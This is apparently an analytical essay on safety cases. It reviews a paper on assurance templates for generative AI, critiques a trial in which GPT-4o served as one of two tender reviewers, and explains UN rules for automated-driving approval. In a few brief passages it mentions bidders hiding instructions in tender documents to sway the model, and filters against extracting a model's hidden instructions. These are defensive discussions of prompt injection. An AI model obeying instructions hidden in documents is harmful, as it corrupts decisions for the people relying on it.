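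The paper's classification table supports the same conclusion. Counting only the studies that explicitly fit a category, 42 used tests or other empirical evidence, 17 used operational data, and just 8 used comparisons with people or other systems, which is the kind of evidence the worked example depends on.

The review's quality scores are hard to trust. Lee and colleagues marked each study from 1 to 5 on eleven questions, but the last 84 studies in the list have only five different sets of marks, which repeat in the same order almost without a break. Separate readings of 84 papers seem unlikely to produce that pattern. The effect on the review is probably limited, because Lee and colleagues used the scores mainly to exclude eleven weak papers.

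### Earlier templates for autonomous vehicles

Lee and colleagues adapted the idea from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind a driverless vehicle carrying equipment over well-managed ground, and a surveillance drone. Their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on three others: the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour, the system meets them when it enters service, and it will continue to meet them. Separate templates cover the requirements, the hazard analysis, a monitor for a machine-learning component, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time.

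The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues also record "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and the case has to address them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. At the benefits office, a new sample showing omissions in 4% of letters would rebut the claim that the rate is below 2%. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the raters who checked the summaries turned out to work for the supplier, the true rate might still be below 2%, but their test would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

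Similarly, a test report used as evidence has to support two claims: that its contents demonstrate the point and that the report is trustworthy. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the demand for evidence could go on forever, since the evidence of trustworthiness needs evidence too.

Bloomfield and colleagues were modest about what their templates could do. They wanted the templates to handle the routine parts and support the user's own reasoning, unlike a standard form for a will, which leaves only blanks to fill. They had discussed the templates with experts at two workshops in 2020 but had not yet applied them to a particular vehicle.

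### Types of claim, argument and evidence

Lee and colleagues found the earlier templates too narrow for generative AI and widened the range. They divide claims into three groups. An assertion-based claim is a statement that a system is safe, either absolutely or relative to something else, for example "the summariser leaves out no more facts than the clerks who used to write the summaries". A constrained claim holds only under stated conditions, such as "for typed letters in English". A capability-based claim relies on something the system cannot do, such as sending messages to applicants.

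How an auditor checks a capability-based claim depends on what limits the model. The auditor can inspect a filter outside the model that blocks harmful requests, but if training has taught the model to refuse them, the auditor needs people to try hard to make it comply.

There are six types of argument, illustrated here with the benefits office:

| Argument | Reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several safeguards together meet the safety criteria | If the summary omits a fact, the caseworker can still find it in the letter |
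| Comparative | The system is no worse than a reference | The summariser omits no more facts than the clerks did |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer followed a risk framework | Fewer than one refusal in 1,000 is wrong because of an omission |
| Causal or explanatory | Someone has found the cause of a failure and removed it | The software was cutting off long letters, and now it splits them |
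| Capability-oriented | The system is unable to do the harm | The summariser has no access to the payment system |
| Normative | The developer followed a recognised standard | The supplier complies with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI |

Evidence comes in seven families. The last column adapts the quality criteria that Lee and colleagues give:

| Evidence | Example | What an auditor should check |
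|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Raters compare 1,000 summaries with the letters | Are the letters representative, and can others repeat the test? |
| Comparative | Clerks and software summarise the same letters | Is the comparison fair, and is the difference more than chance? |
| Model-based | A simulation estimates how many omissions lead to wrong refusals | Are the assumptions visible, and do real data support them? |
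| Expert-derived | Welfare lawyers judge which omissions are material | Do the experts have varied backgrounds, and did they record their disagreements? |
| Formal methods | A proof shows that the software cannot alter payment records | Does the proof describe the software as installed? |
| Operational | The office checks a sample of letters every month | Are the records recent and authentic, and do they show the software version? |
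| Mechanistic | Researchers trace which parts of a letter the model used | Can others reproduce the result, and does it cover enough letters? |

The types overlap by design, so there is little need to spend long deciding which label fits. They are most useful for showing what evidence to expect, but they do not show whether an argument is good, and some of the paper's own sample arguments are poor. One is that a system is safe because it complies with a framework and no compliant system poses an unacceptable risk. The EU's AI Act relies on a similar premise, with Article 82 as the safeguard for when it fails.

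Another sample argument concerns software that evaluates documents. Someone approved the software before deployment, it passed more than 95% of its fairness and robustness tests, only authorised people can change its parameters, and staff detect and log incidents or drift within 24 hours. Lee and colleagues present the conclusion that the software is acceptable and safe as a deduction, but it follows only if these four conditions are enough, and nobody has argued that they are. An auditor would also need to know what happened in the tests the software failed. The auditor could still reuse the list, because it contains an evidence obligation, a monitoring rule and an approval.

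### The four patterns

A pattern combines types of claim, argument and evidence to deal with a recurring problem. The first pattern, discovery-driven evaluation, is for systems whose abilities and hazards can be discovered only through testing. Its evidence includes adversarial tests, stress tests, investigations of why the model failed, and records of how staff responded to incidents. One part of the argument shows that access limits and other controls work. Another explains each risk testers discovered and what the developer did about it, such as adding a filter to stop users extracting the model's hidden instructions. A third uses new tests to estimate the remaining risk. A newly discovered hazard is therefore the natural trigger for reopening the second and third parts. An audit template should also name someone other than the developer to approve the fix, because people who have just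 repaired a fault are quick to believe it is gone.

The second pattern covers marginal risk without ground truth. Because nobody has correct answers to test the system against, the developer argues that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one and compares the two on substitute measures, such as how often reviewers agree. Official acceptance of the old procedure makes it a legitimate baseline, so that acceptance serves much the same purpose as an approval. After deployment, the organisation monitors agreement and fairness, and should reopen the case if a result falls outside the accepted range.

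Continuous evolution, the third pattern, is for systems that change after approval, including those built on another company's model, which may change without notice. A new model version, retraining, fresh data or access to another tool would require the developer to renew the affected claims and evidence. Some of that evidence may be live measurements known as safety performance indicators. Logs, drift reports and approval records must identify the version they refer to, which would help a provider work out whether it has made a substantial modification under the EU Act. But Lee and colleagues also sketch a shortcut, in which a new version counts as safe because two earlier versions ran safely for over a year and it does at least as well on their safety benchmarks. This works only if the benchmarks measured whatever kept the earlier versions safe.

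The fourth pattern compares an estimate of risk with a threshold. The evidence comes from statistical models or simulations, with their assumptions and uncertainty stated. Someone has to approve the threshold beforehand, and an estimate above it should block deployment or reopen the case. In the paper's example, the organisation has approved a limit of 0.25 and the system scores 0.18. Without a unit or a margin of error, those numbers mean very little. If the uncertainty were 0.1 either way, the true value could exceed the limit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real thresholds are often incomplete or overlapping, so a system may have to satisfy several.

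Developers can combine the patterns. A customer-service chatbot might need the first for adversarial testing, the second for comparison with human staff and the third for updates. Whoever fills in the patterns still has to choose and defend the limits.

### A builder, a validator and a registry

Lee and colleagues also propose three tools for managing the cases: a builder, a validator and a registry. The builder would help developers turn a risk assessment into claims and a list of required evidence, then update the case after each round of design or testing. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use the validator to check that a case is complete, consistent and in line with standards, that its evidence is authentic and that the controls still work. The registry would store verified cases so oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes between versions.

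Under the EU Act, the validator would matter most for systems that providers assess themselves. It would help only if someone were required to use it and read the argument as well as checking that every part was present. Developers who reuse a template also reuse its mistakes, so an auditor who found a faulty test in one case could use the registry to look up all the others that had copied it.

### Replacing one of two tender reviewers

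The case study concerns government tenders. Traditionally, two people independently score each bid on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk, and settle disagreements by discussion or with help from a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replaced one of the two. It received the bid, the relevant policies and the scoring rules. The developers chose not to train it on past decisions, because a model that had learned to imitate the reviewers would agree with them too easily.

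Nobody knows the correct score for a bid. The companion paper, *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), gives four reasons why correct answers may be unavailable. They may be unknowable, too expensive to establish, or delayed, as when a supplier's fraud emerges years later. Or an organisation may withhold them, for instance to prevent anyone from measuring its staff's performance. Chen and colleagues therefore measure marginal risk, the risk of the new arrangement minus the risk of the old one. They assume the old arrangement's risk is tolerable, but admit that people often accept such systems only because nothing has gone badly wrong or no better alternative exists.

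Lee and colleagues adopt this approach. They claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, and support the claim with a trial on 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of humans had an "inconsistency" of 3.0%, and pairs of one human and the model had 2.8%:

marginal risk = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points

The acceptance margin was 5%, with 95% confidence. Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer alongside the existing process or as a partial replacement for it.

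### Checking the numbers

This is a non-inferiority argument, which is common in clinical trials. Researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment can acceptably be, then check whether the whole plausible range for the difference lies within that margin, so the conclusion depends as much on the choice of margin as on the data.

The paper's statistical test does not match its definition of marginal risk. Lee and colleagues define marginal risk as the difference between the two rates, which is −0.2 points. But when they report the test, they give the difference as 2.8%, which is the new arrangement's own rate, and compare that with the 5% margin. A test done this way ignores the human baseline. If human pairs had been inconsistent only 0.5% of the time, the new arrangement would still have passed, even though its rate would have been more than five times as high.

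The paper also never defines inconsistency. The rate can't be a percentage of the 200 tenders, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6. Perhaps each tender had several scores. With five scores each, 28 and 30 disagreements out of 1,000 would produce the reported rates. But errors in scores on the same tender tend to occur together, so those 1,000 scores would carry less information than scores from 1,000 separate tenders.

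A rough calculation shows what is at stake. It is only illustrative, since it treats the two rates as independent proportions of 200 cases each:

standard error = √(0.028 × 0.972 / 200 + 0.030 × 0.970 / 200) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

95% interval = −0.2 ± 1.96 × 1.7 ≈ −3.5 to +3.1 percentage points

The upper end is below 5, so the correct comparison passes. Whether the comparison in the paper's test line passes depends on how the upper limit is calculated. On the same assumptions, a simple one-sided 95% upper limit for a rate of 2.8% is about 4.7%, which passes. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for rare events, gives about 5.4%, which fails.

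The bigger problem is that the five-point margin is larger than the entire baseline rate. The new arrangement could be inconsistent in almost 8% of cases, against 3% for two people, and still count as no worse. A margin of half the baseline rate, 1.5 points, would be easier to defend. These results would fail it, because they can't rule out an increase of 3 points. If the two arrangements were equally consistent, the trial would need about 2,000 tenders per arrangement to have an 80% chance of passing, or perhaps fewer if both judged the same tenders.

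A generous margin also does more harm each time someone reuses it. If each new version of the software may be up to five points worse than the one before it, inconsistency could climb from 3% to 8%, 13% and 18% without a failed test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that comparing frontier models with those already available can make progressively more dangerous models seem acceptable. As with gradual drift under the AI Act, the remedy is to compare every version with the original baseline, in this case the human pairs.

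### Why agreement is a poor substitute for correctness

Even a perfect statistical test would have shown only that the reviewers agreed about as often as before. If ten of the 200 bids hid a serious problem, such as invented past contracts, the first reviewer might notice five and a careful second reviewer all ten. They would disagree on five bids, or 2.5%, and a third person would investigate and catch the five that the first reviewer missed. A model in the second reviewer's place might be misled by the same confident prose as the first reviewer and miss the same five. Inconsistency would then fall to zero because the second review had become worse, nobody would call in a third person, and five bad bids would go through.

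Chen and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a third reviewer steps in when two weighted scores differ by more than, say, one point. Because this safety mechanism relies on disagreement, software that reduces disagreement may disable it.

Consistency has some value of its own, because bidders deserve equal treatment and a bid's score should not depend on who reads it. The trial gives some support to the claim that, on 200 synthetic tenders, a human and GPT-4o were roughly as consistent as two humans. It does not support the broader claim of "safe, fair and reliable". Lee and colleagues say the trial also measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications, but they report figures only for inconsistency.

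Breast screening has a similar arrangement and much better evidence. In the Swedish and Danish programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and researchers have tested AI as a replacement for one of them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which a radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09).

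A high agreement rate between readers can hide missed cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* checked readings of 257,671 Danish mammograms against biopsies and up to 24 months of follow-up. Double reading by humans correctly cleared 97.9% of the cancer-free cases but caught only 73.9% of the cancers. Because most women screened are healthy, two readers could agree on nearly every image and still miss about a quarter of the cancers.

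A government can eventually find out which suppliers delivered, just as medical researchers can wait for outcomes that take years to appear. Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised 105,915 women, later counted the cancers that emerged between screenings. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, there were 12% fewer in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

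### What a reviewer should have asked for

The first request should have been for a definition of inconsistency and a reason for the 5% margin, and the next for planted errors. Because Lee and colleagues used synthetic tenders, they could have written known defects into some of them, such as an expired certificate or a price that didn't add up, and counted how many each pair caught. The results for those bids could then have been checked against known answers. Chen and colleagues recommend saving scarce checks against the truth for critical or high-risk cases.

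The reviewer could also ask for bids from five years ago, have both kinds of pair score them blind, and see which scores better predicted late delivery, overspending or fraud. This test would be imperfect, because nobody knows how the losing bidders would have performed, but it would measure something the government cares about. The reviewer should also split the results by type of bidder, because a model that favours polished writing could disadvantage small firms without changing the overall rate of agreement.

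A reviewer should also have asked how people would use the software after the trial. Both members of each pair scored independently in the trial, but Lee and colleagues say the deployed system assists the remaining human with structured assessments and justifications. If the human reads those before scoring, the two scores are no longer independent, and agreement will rise because the AI has influenced the human's score. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes another CSIRO tool, for evaluating documents, that prevents this by making reviewers finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's. The tender system's assurance case should include that rule as a claim, with access logs as evidence.

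Bidders have money at stake and will learn what kind of bid the model rates highly. Some may hide instructions to it in their documents. Lee and colleagues name adversarial testing as typical evidence for a comparative argument, but they list none for this case. A second human reviewer might also be fooled, but a bidder can test a hundred drafts on GPT-4o before submitting one, which would be hard to do with a person.

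Finally, the recommendation to keep monitoring agreement and fairness needs thresholds and a defined response when they are crossed. The monitoring should raise an alarm when agreement is unusually high as well as when it is low. A third person should review a random sample of the bids on which human and model agree, because nobody would otherwise look at those bids again. If OpenAI changes or withdraws the model, the second human reviewer should return until the new version has passed the same tests.

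## The UN regulation that requires a safety case for automated driving

Lee and colleagues wrote the tender system's safety case to illustrate a template. Many countries will soon legally require companies that build self-driving vehicles to write a safety case, which an authority must review before the vehicles go on sale.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) in June 2026. Both apply to automated driving systems, which handle all steering, braking and monitoring of the road under stated conditions. Some of these systems may ask a person to take over, and others need no driver. The rules do not cover cruise control or lane-keeping aids.

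The regulations set few pass-or-fail thresholds. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict tests. The session report appears in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the World Forum's papers.

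### Where the regulations apply

R185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. These members use type approval, so an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Members that apply a regulation also accept each other's approvals under it (Inside Global Tech, 2026, a law firm's blog).

R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the agreement's members on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the expected start of the new rules about a month after the June vote, which was too early for R185.

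GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and it is not binding by itself. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each member should start working out how much of the regulation to adopt domestically, and a member that decides it can't adopt the regulation must explain why in writing. NHTSA requested comments on the draft through that notice in January.

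China has already published a mandatory standard that builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA is instead working on voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

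Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a lot depends on the first authority to read a safety case. Switzerland asked whether the draft's rules on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that merely accept an approval. Britain's representative explained that they apply only to the authority that grants it. If that authority misses a bad argument, other countries may have no reason to re-examine it until something goes wrong.

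### From audit to approval

The drafters' last amendments in June mostly filled in brackets and corrected numbering, though they also changed some rules on fallback manoeuvres and data recording. The January draft is therefore a good guide to most of the adopted text.

Under that draft, the manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is the set of procedures, roles and records it uses to manage safety from development through years of use. Internal and external auditors check this system periodically. According to *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, published by Germany's approval authority, the KBA, an earlier EU regulation already requires a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system before the KBA can approve a vehicle.

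A draft guidance document sets out what the authority should look for in this audit. The company's safety policy should contain principles, objectives and evidence of commitment to safety, recognise the risks inherent in automated driving, and describe who governs safety and how the company involves its staff. Some proposed revisions would lower expectations. One mentions only the existence of communication channels, where an earlier draft referred to "effective communication channels". Another, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would delete a sentence about actively developing staff competence and refer to the existence of training plans. The stated aim is to streamline the text, but an auditor who follows the revised wording literally could approve a training plan that the company has never used.

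The safety case must support the claim that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, points out that each automated feature needs its own case. The manufacturer must describe the feature's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it designed the feature for, including places, types of road, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. For that domain, the manufacturer must identify the hazards, show how it has dealt with them and show that it has tested the system enough for its intended use.

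Suppose a carmaker has built a system that drives on motorways in dry weather and daylight, at up to 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second. One of its claims is that the car stops for a stationary vehicle in its lane. If the system takes half a second to react and the brakes reduce the speed by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs this much room:

stopping distance = 30.6 × 0.5 + 30.6² / (2 × 7) ≈ 15 + 67 = 82 metres

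The carmaker simulates 100,000 variations of this situation, far more than it could stage on a track. The regulations accept simulation alongside track and road tests, but the carmaker has to show that the simulator is credible and that its staff understand the simulator's limits. So it repeats 40 of the simulated runs on a track and finds that in low sun the real system takes 0.75 seconds to react. With that delay, the car needs about 90 metres to stop. Any low-sun simulation in which the car stopped with less than eight metres to spare no longer supports the claim, and the carmaker has to correct the simulator and repeat those runs.

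The requirements for simulators are detailed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main US car industry association, complains that they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. That seems intrusive, but an outsider who saw only the simulator's results could not have noticed the missing quarter of a second.

The authority then evaluates the case and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, and it can also run its own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), bases the choice of test scenarios on the feature, its operating conditions and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also work from the safety claims. For the motorway system, an assessor might put a stationary lorry just beyond the brow of a hill on a sunny evening.

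The proposal allows assessors to run confirmatory tests virtually if the simulator can handle the scenario. This saves money, but tests run on the carmaker's simulator are subject to its faults, and would have missed the problem with low sun. At least a few of the tests should take place on a track.

If the authority is satisfied, it grants the approval. Under GTR 26, an assessor whom the country designates may do the review instead. In both cases, someone outside the manufacturer reviews the safety case before launch, which the AI Act does not require for most of the systems in its Annex III.

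### What the regulations fix and what they leave open

In effect, the drafters wrote the top of a safety-case template and left each manufacturer to write the rest:

| Part of the case | What the regulations fix | What the manufacturer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Top claims | No unreasonable risk; safety at least equal to a competent and careful human driver | How to measure both |
| Driving behaviour | The system causes no collisions, obeys traffic rules, and detects and responds to relevant objects and events | Numerical limits, such as following distances |
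| Operating conditions | The headings under which to describe them | The conditions themselves |
| Argument | It must link claims to evidence | The sub-claims and the reasoning |
| Evidence | Simulation, track tests and real-world tests, with proof of their credibility | How much of each |
| Monitoring | Types of occurrence to report | Most indicators and warning limits |

The Alliance's objection to the evidence requirement is that the draft has no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation and so risks an endless obligation to test. A safety case can limit that obligation if the carmaker proposes a stopping rule in advance and defends it. For example, the rule might be to stop after 3,000 track runs without a failure, which would put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided the runs resemble real traffic.

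The fixed parts have faults too. Sections 6 and 7 of R185 contain requirements, and section 8 sets out what the authority assesses. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials listed requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. They asked whether to align section 8, simplify it or remove it. Aligning it would be better for auditors, because companies will probably put less effort into requirements that nobody has to assess.

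Another fault is in the paragraph on handing control back to the user. A reader could take it to mean that the system must start the handover whenever the user asks, even if the user isn't ready to drive. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to clarify it. They also propose that the car's films and other entertainment should stop when the handover begins, and that the system should bring the car to a safe stop if the user hasn't properly engaged in time. Every carmaker that builds such a system will start from the same paragraph, so a mistake in it could end up in all their safety cases.

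### As safe as a competent and careful driver

Nobody has quantified the benchmark. The draft guidance treats it as a general concept for comparison and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it, with allowance for national differences. Manufacturers may combine several approaches, and authorities should not presume that any one is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The guidance gives examples of reference-driver approaches and behaviour-based approaches.

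With a reference driver, the carmaker works out how a careful human would have performed in the same situation. The motorway system needs 90 metres to stop in low sun. A human who reacts in one second and brakes equally hard needs 97 metres, so the system does better. If the human reacts in 0.7 seconds, the stopping distance is 88 metres and the system does slightly worse. Both reaction times are plausible for an alert driver already looking at the obstacle. The authority should therefore ask where the carmaker got its reaction time, and whether it chose that value before or after the track tests.

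A behaviour-based approach could start from a list of things careful drivers do, such as leaving a two-second gap or slowing down beside a broken-down car. The carmaker would then show that its system does them too. This is easier to test, but a system could do everything on the list and still fail in a situation the list doesn't cover.

Crash statistics offer a more direct comparison. According to the guidance, data on human drivers need to be selected, processed and interpreted appropriately. Motorways have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets, so the motorway system would look safer than it is if compared with drivers on all roads. The carmaker would also have to exclude drunk and distracted drivers from its reference group, which is difficult because records often don't show how far such people drove.

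Even with perfect records, serious crashes are too rare to show before launch whether the system is as safe as a careful driver. If careful drivers caused one per 50 million kilometres on motorways, the system would have to drive about 150 million kilometres without causing one before the carmaker could say with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take 10,000 cars a year, with each driving itself for 15,000 kilometres. Before launch, the carmaker therefore has to rely on simulations, staged tests and near misses, and on an argument about why those predict crashes.

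The Alliance objects that the benchmark has no objective measure and that research on one is still under way. It would prefer performance measures and acceptance criteria for particular scenarios. Consumer Reports, which usually wants stricter rules than the industry does, also considers the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. In response, the draft guidance only confirms that manufacturers may choose. That is understandable while the research continues, but two authorities could then accept quite different standards of careful driving. The authorities could at least publish the reference drivers they have accepted, so that later applicants have to justify using a weaker one.

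### Reports from the road

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use the findings to update its hazard analysis. Consumer Reports describes three tiers of reporting. The manufacturer promptly notifies the authority of critical occurrences, sends short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodically reports on broader trends.

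In the January draft, the thresholds for significant and critical occurrences include injuries that need medical attention and vehicle damage that requires towing. Manufacturers must also report failures to meet the driving requirements, some maintenance problems, and cybersecurity problems. The cybersecurity category may expand. Earlier guidance gave a compromised control unit as an example, whereas a proposed revision refers to any identified threat to a safety-relevant unit, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The list therefore includes problems that have not yet hurt anyone, unlike the serious incidents that providers must report under the AI Act.

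The Alliance thinks these thresholds would produce many useless reports. An injury that needs medical attention might only need a bandage from a pharmacy, and a modern car may need towing after a gentle bump damages a sensor. The Alliance prefers the crash-reporting thresholds that NHTSA already applies. Its objection to reporting such minor injuries is reasonable, but a damaged sensor is worth knowing about if many cars have the same weakness.

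Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to report the distance driven as well. Without it, an authority can't tell whether five crashes are many or few. If the carmaker had claimed at most one serious crash per 50 million kilometres, five in 60 million would be strong evidence against the claim. A system that just met the limit would have five or more crashes over that distance less than 1% of the time. Five in 300 million kilometres would be consistent with the claim.

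Other indicators can give warning before a crash. A European Commission paper of October 2026 tested two of them on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The two were the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, which is that distance divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. For example, a 40-metre distance that shrinks by 10 metres per second gives four seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

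Those are good scores, but they would not justify stopping a fleet after a single alarm. Suppose a warning limit catches 80% of crashes and also flags 20% of ordinary journeys. If one journey in 10,000 ends in a crash, only about one flag in 2,500 comes from a journey that ends in a crash. Such indicators are better for detecting a change across a fleet, such as a doubling of alarms after an update. Researchers would also need to test them on automated vehicles, which may brake late or follow closely in different circumstances than people do.

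Each vehicle must carry a data recorder, which an authority can use to investigate an individual event. The recorder stores safety-related data, protects them from tampering and makes them available in a standard format.

The authority's power to force a remedy comes mostly from the surrounding law. Under Article 4 of the 1958 agreement, a country that finds vehicles do not conform to their approval tells the authority that granted it, which must make sure the manufacturer corrects the problem. EU vehicle law also allows national authorities to order corrections and recalls. The authority can point to the limit the fleet has exceeded if the safety case makes a numerical claim, but if the case claims only that the system drives carefully, the carmaker can dispute what "carefully" means while the cars stay on the road.

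In October the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should also have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. This would be valuable because thousands of cars with the same software can fail in the same way at the same time.

### Software updates

An update can make some of the evidence out of date without visibly changing the car. If the carmaker improves how its system recognises obstacles, the brake measurements remain valid, but the 0.75-second reaction time does not. The 150 million kilometres may not count towards the new version either, unless the carmaker can argue that the update leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged.

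R185 has its own rules on approval after production and works alongside UN Regulation No. 156, which governs how manufacturers manage software updates. A new series of amendments to No. 156 requires an identification number for approval-relevant software when manufacturers update registered vehicles, so that authorities can tell which version a car is running. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers may apply for separate approvals for software in new cars and in cars already on the road, and authorities should avoid duplicating tests where possible. As with a substantial modification under the AI Act, the links in a safety case would show which tests an update affects.

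The Alliance complains that the rules for changing the operating conditions after certification are unclear. This matters commercially because a carmaker will want to extend a system to rain, darkness and new roads step by step. For each extension, the carmaker should add the new hazards and evidence to the safety case. For example, a system that stops in time on dry tarmac might need 50% more distance when the road is wet.

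The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers also run an AI management system, with procedures for data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. One aim is to avoid a new approval each time a manufacturer updates a model. That could work if the authority also approved limits on what an update may change, as regulators do with pre-agreed changes to medical software, because an update that follows a good procedure can still make the vehicle drive worse.

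Japan has raised a harder problem with some newer systems, which use one AI model for the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions. In an older design, a safety case can make one claim about detecting a lorry and another about braking for it. With a single model, engineers may be unable to separate the two, and after a crash they may be unable to reproduce the error or find its cause. Japan wants regulators to identify the issues before they consider amendments. In the meantime, safety cases for such systems will have to rely more on tests of complete driving behaviour and on independent safeguards such as a separate emergency brake.

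Britain is also considering whether authorities could approve the driving system separately from the car. A supplier that sells the same system to six carmakers would then avoid six separate assessments. But the supplier might withhold information that a carmaker needs, and it would be less clear who was legally responsible. Each carmaker would still have to test how the system works with its own brakes and sensors.

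### What carmakers dispute

The Alliance supported the adoption of GTR 26 but asked NHTSA to be careful about using its text in the United States. American law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance therefore objected to the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which it considered unachievable given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the laws of physics. It suggested a standard based on unreasonable risk instead.

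The rule covers only collisions that the system's driving causes, so a crash in which another driver hits the car from behind at a red light does not violate it. No carmaker can prove before launch that its system will never cause a collision. The rule therefore makes more sense as a trigger for investigating every collision the system causes after launch. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal for the guidance would remove "collision" from the examples of a failure to meet the driving requirements. That would be harmless as long as investigators still ask who or what caused each crash.

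The Alliance also objects to the requirement to obey traffic rules, because American states and cities write their own rules and many of these rules call for judgement. For example, a careful driver may cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree. A manufacturer could list in its safety case the exceptions it allows and the evidence that its system recognises them. An assessor would find this more useful than a bare promise to obey the law.

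The most far-reaching objection is that the regulations should govern how the vehicle performs instead of a company's internal processes and documents. The Alliance argues that process rules set no minimum level of safety and that outside reviewers bring subjective judgements. Both points are true, but the Alliance also says that nobody can yet quantify the human benchmark. Until somebody does, regulators have little choice but to examine how the manufacturer concluded that the vehicle is safe.

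Consumer Reports, by contrast, fears that if the United States adopted safety cases but kept self-certification, manufacturers could write cases that no outsider examined. It wants NHTSA or independent experts to assess the cases, and it wants vehicles to keep meeting existing federal standards. This seems right, because a carmaker that assesses its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing.

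The international carmakers' association welcomed both texts, but the FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). The guidance on how to apply R185 is unfinished. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so R185 could be in force for more than a month before authorities have agreed on the guidance.

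### The EU's earlier regulation and the AI Act

The EU already had rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally covered vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. It could therefore apply to a robotaxi confined to one district but not to a private car that drove itself on any motorway.

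The 2022 regulation combines performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer. In the application form, the manufacturer provides acceptance criteria, the choice of test scenarios and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer that has completed the form already has much of the material for a safety case under R185.

The two regulations use different benchmarks, however. The Commission defined unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose human drivers on a shuttle route cause four injury crashes per million kilometres, and careful and competent drivers cause two. An automated shuttle that causes three would pass the Commission's test and fail the UN's. Because the Commission's definition concerns overall risk, a shuttle that protected its passengers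 better could also pass the Commission's test even if it injured more cyclists. A safety case should therefore make separate claims about each group.

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to these vehicles. EU vehicle-approval law is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts AI in products covered by that section from nearly all of the duties on providers and deployers. EU lawmakers wanted to keep the existing approval authorities and procedures so that carmakers would not have to satisfy two systems. The Act instead amended the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws for AI safety components.

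How much of the AI Act applies to automated vehicles therefore depends on the rules the Commission writes. The Act's rules on data, for example, require developers to look for harmful biases. A system that recognised adults reliably but often overlooked children could still have a good overall crash record, and an authority would notice the problem only if the safety case reported results by age or height. The exemption covers only the vehicle and its parts. If a robotaxi company uses AI to choose which mechanics to hire, the Act applies to that software as usual.

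### When driverless cars enter a closed motorway

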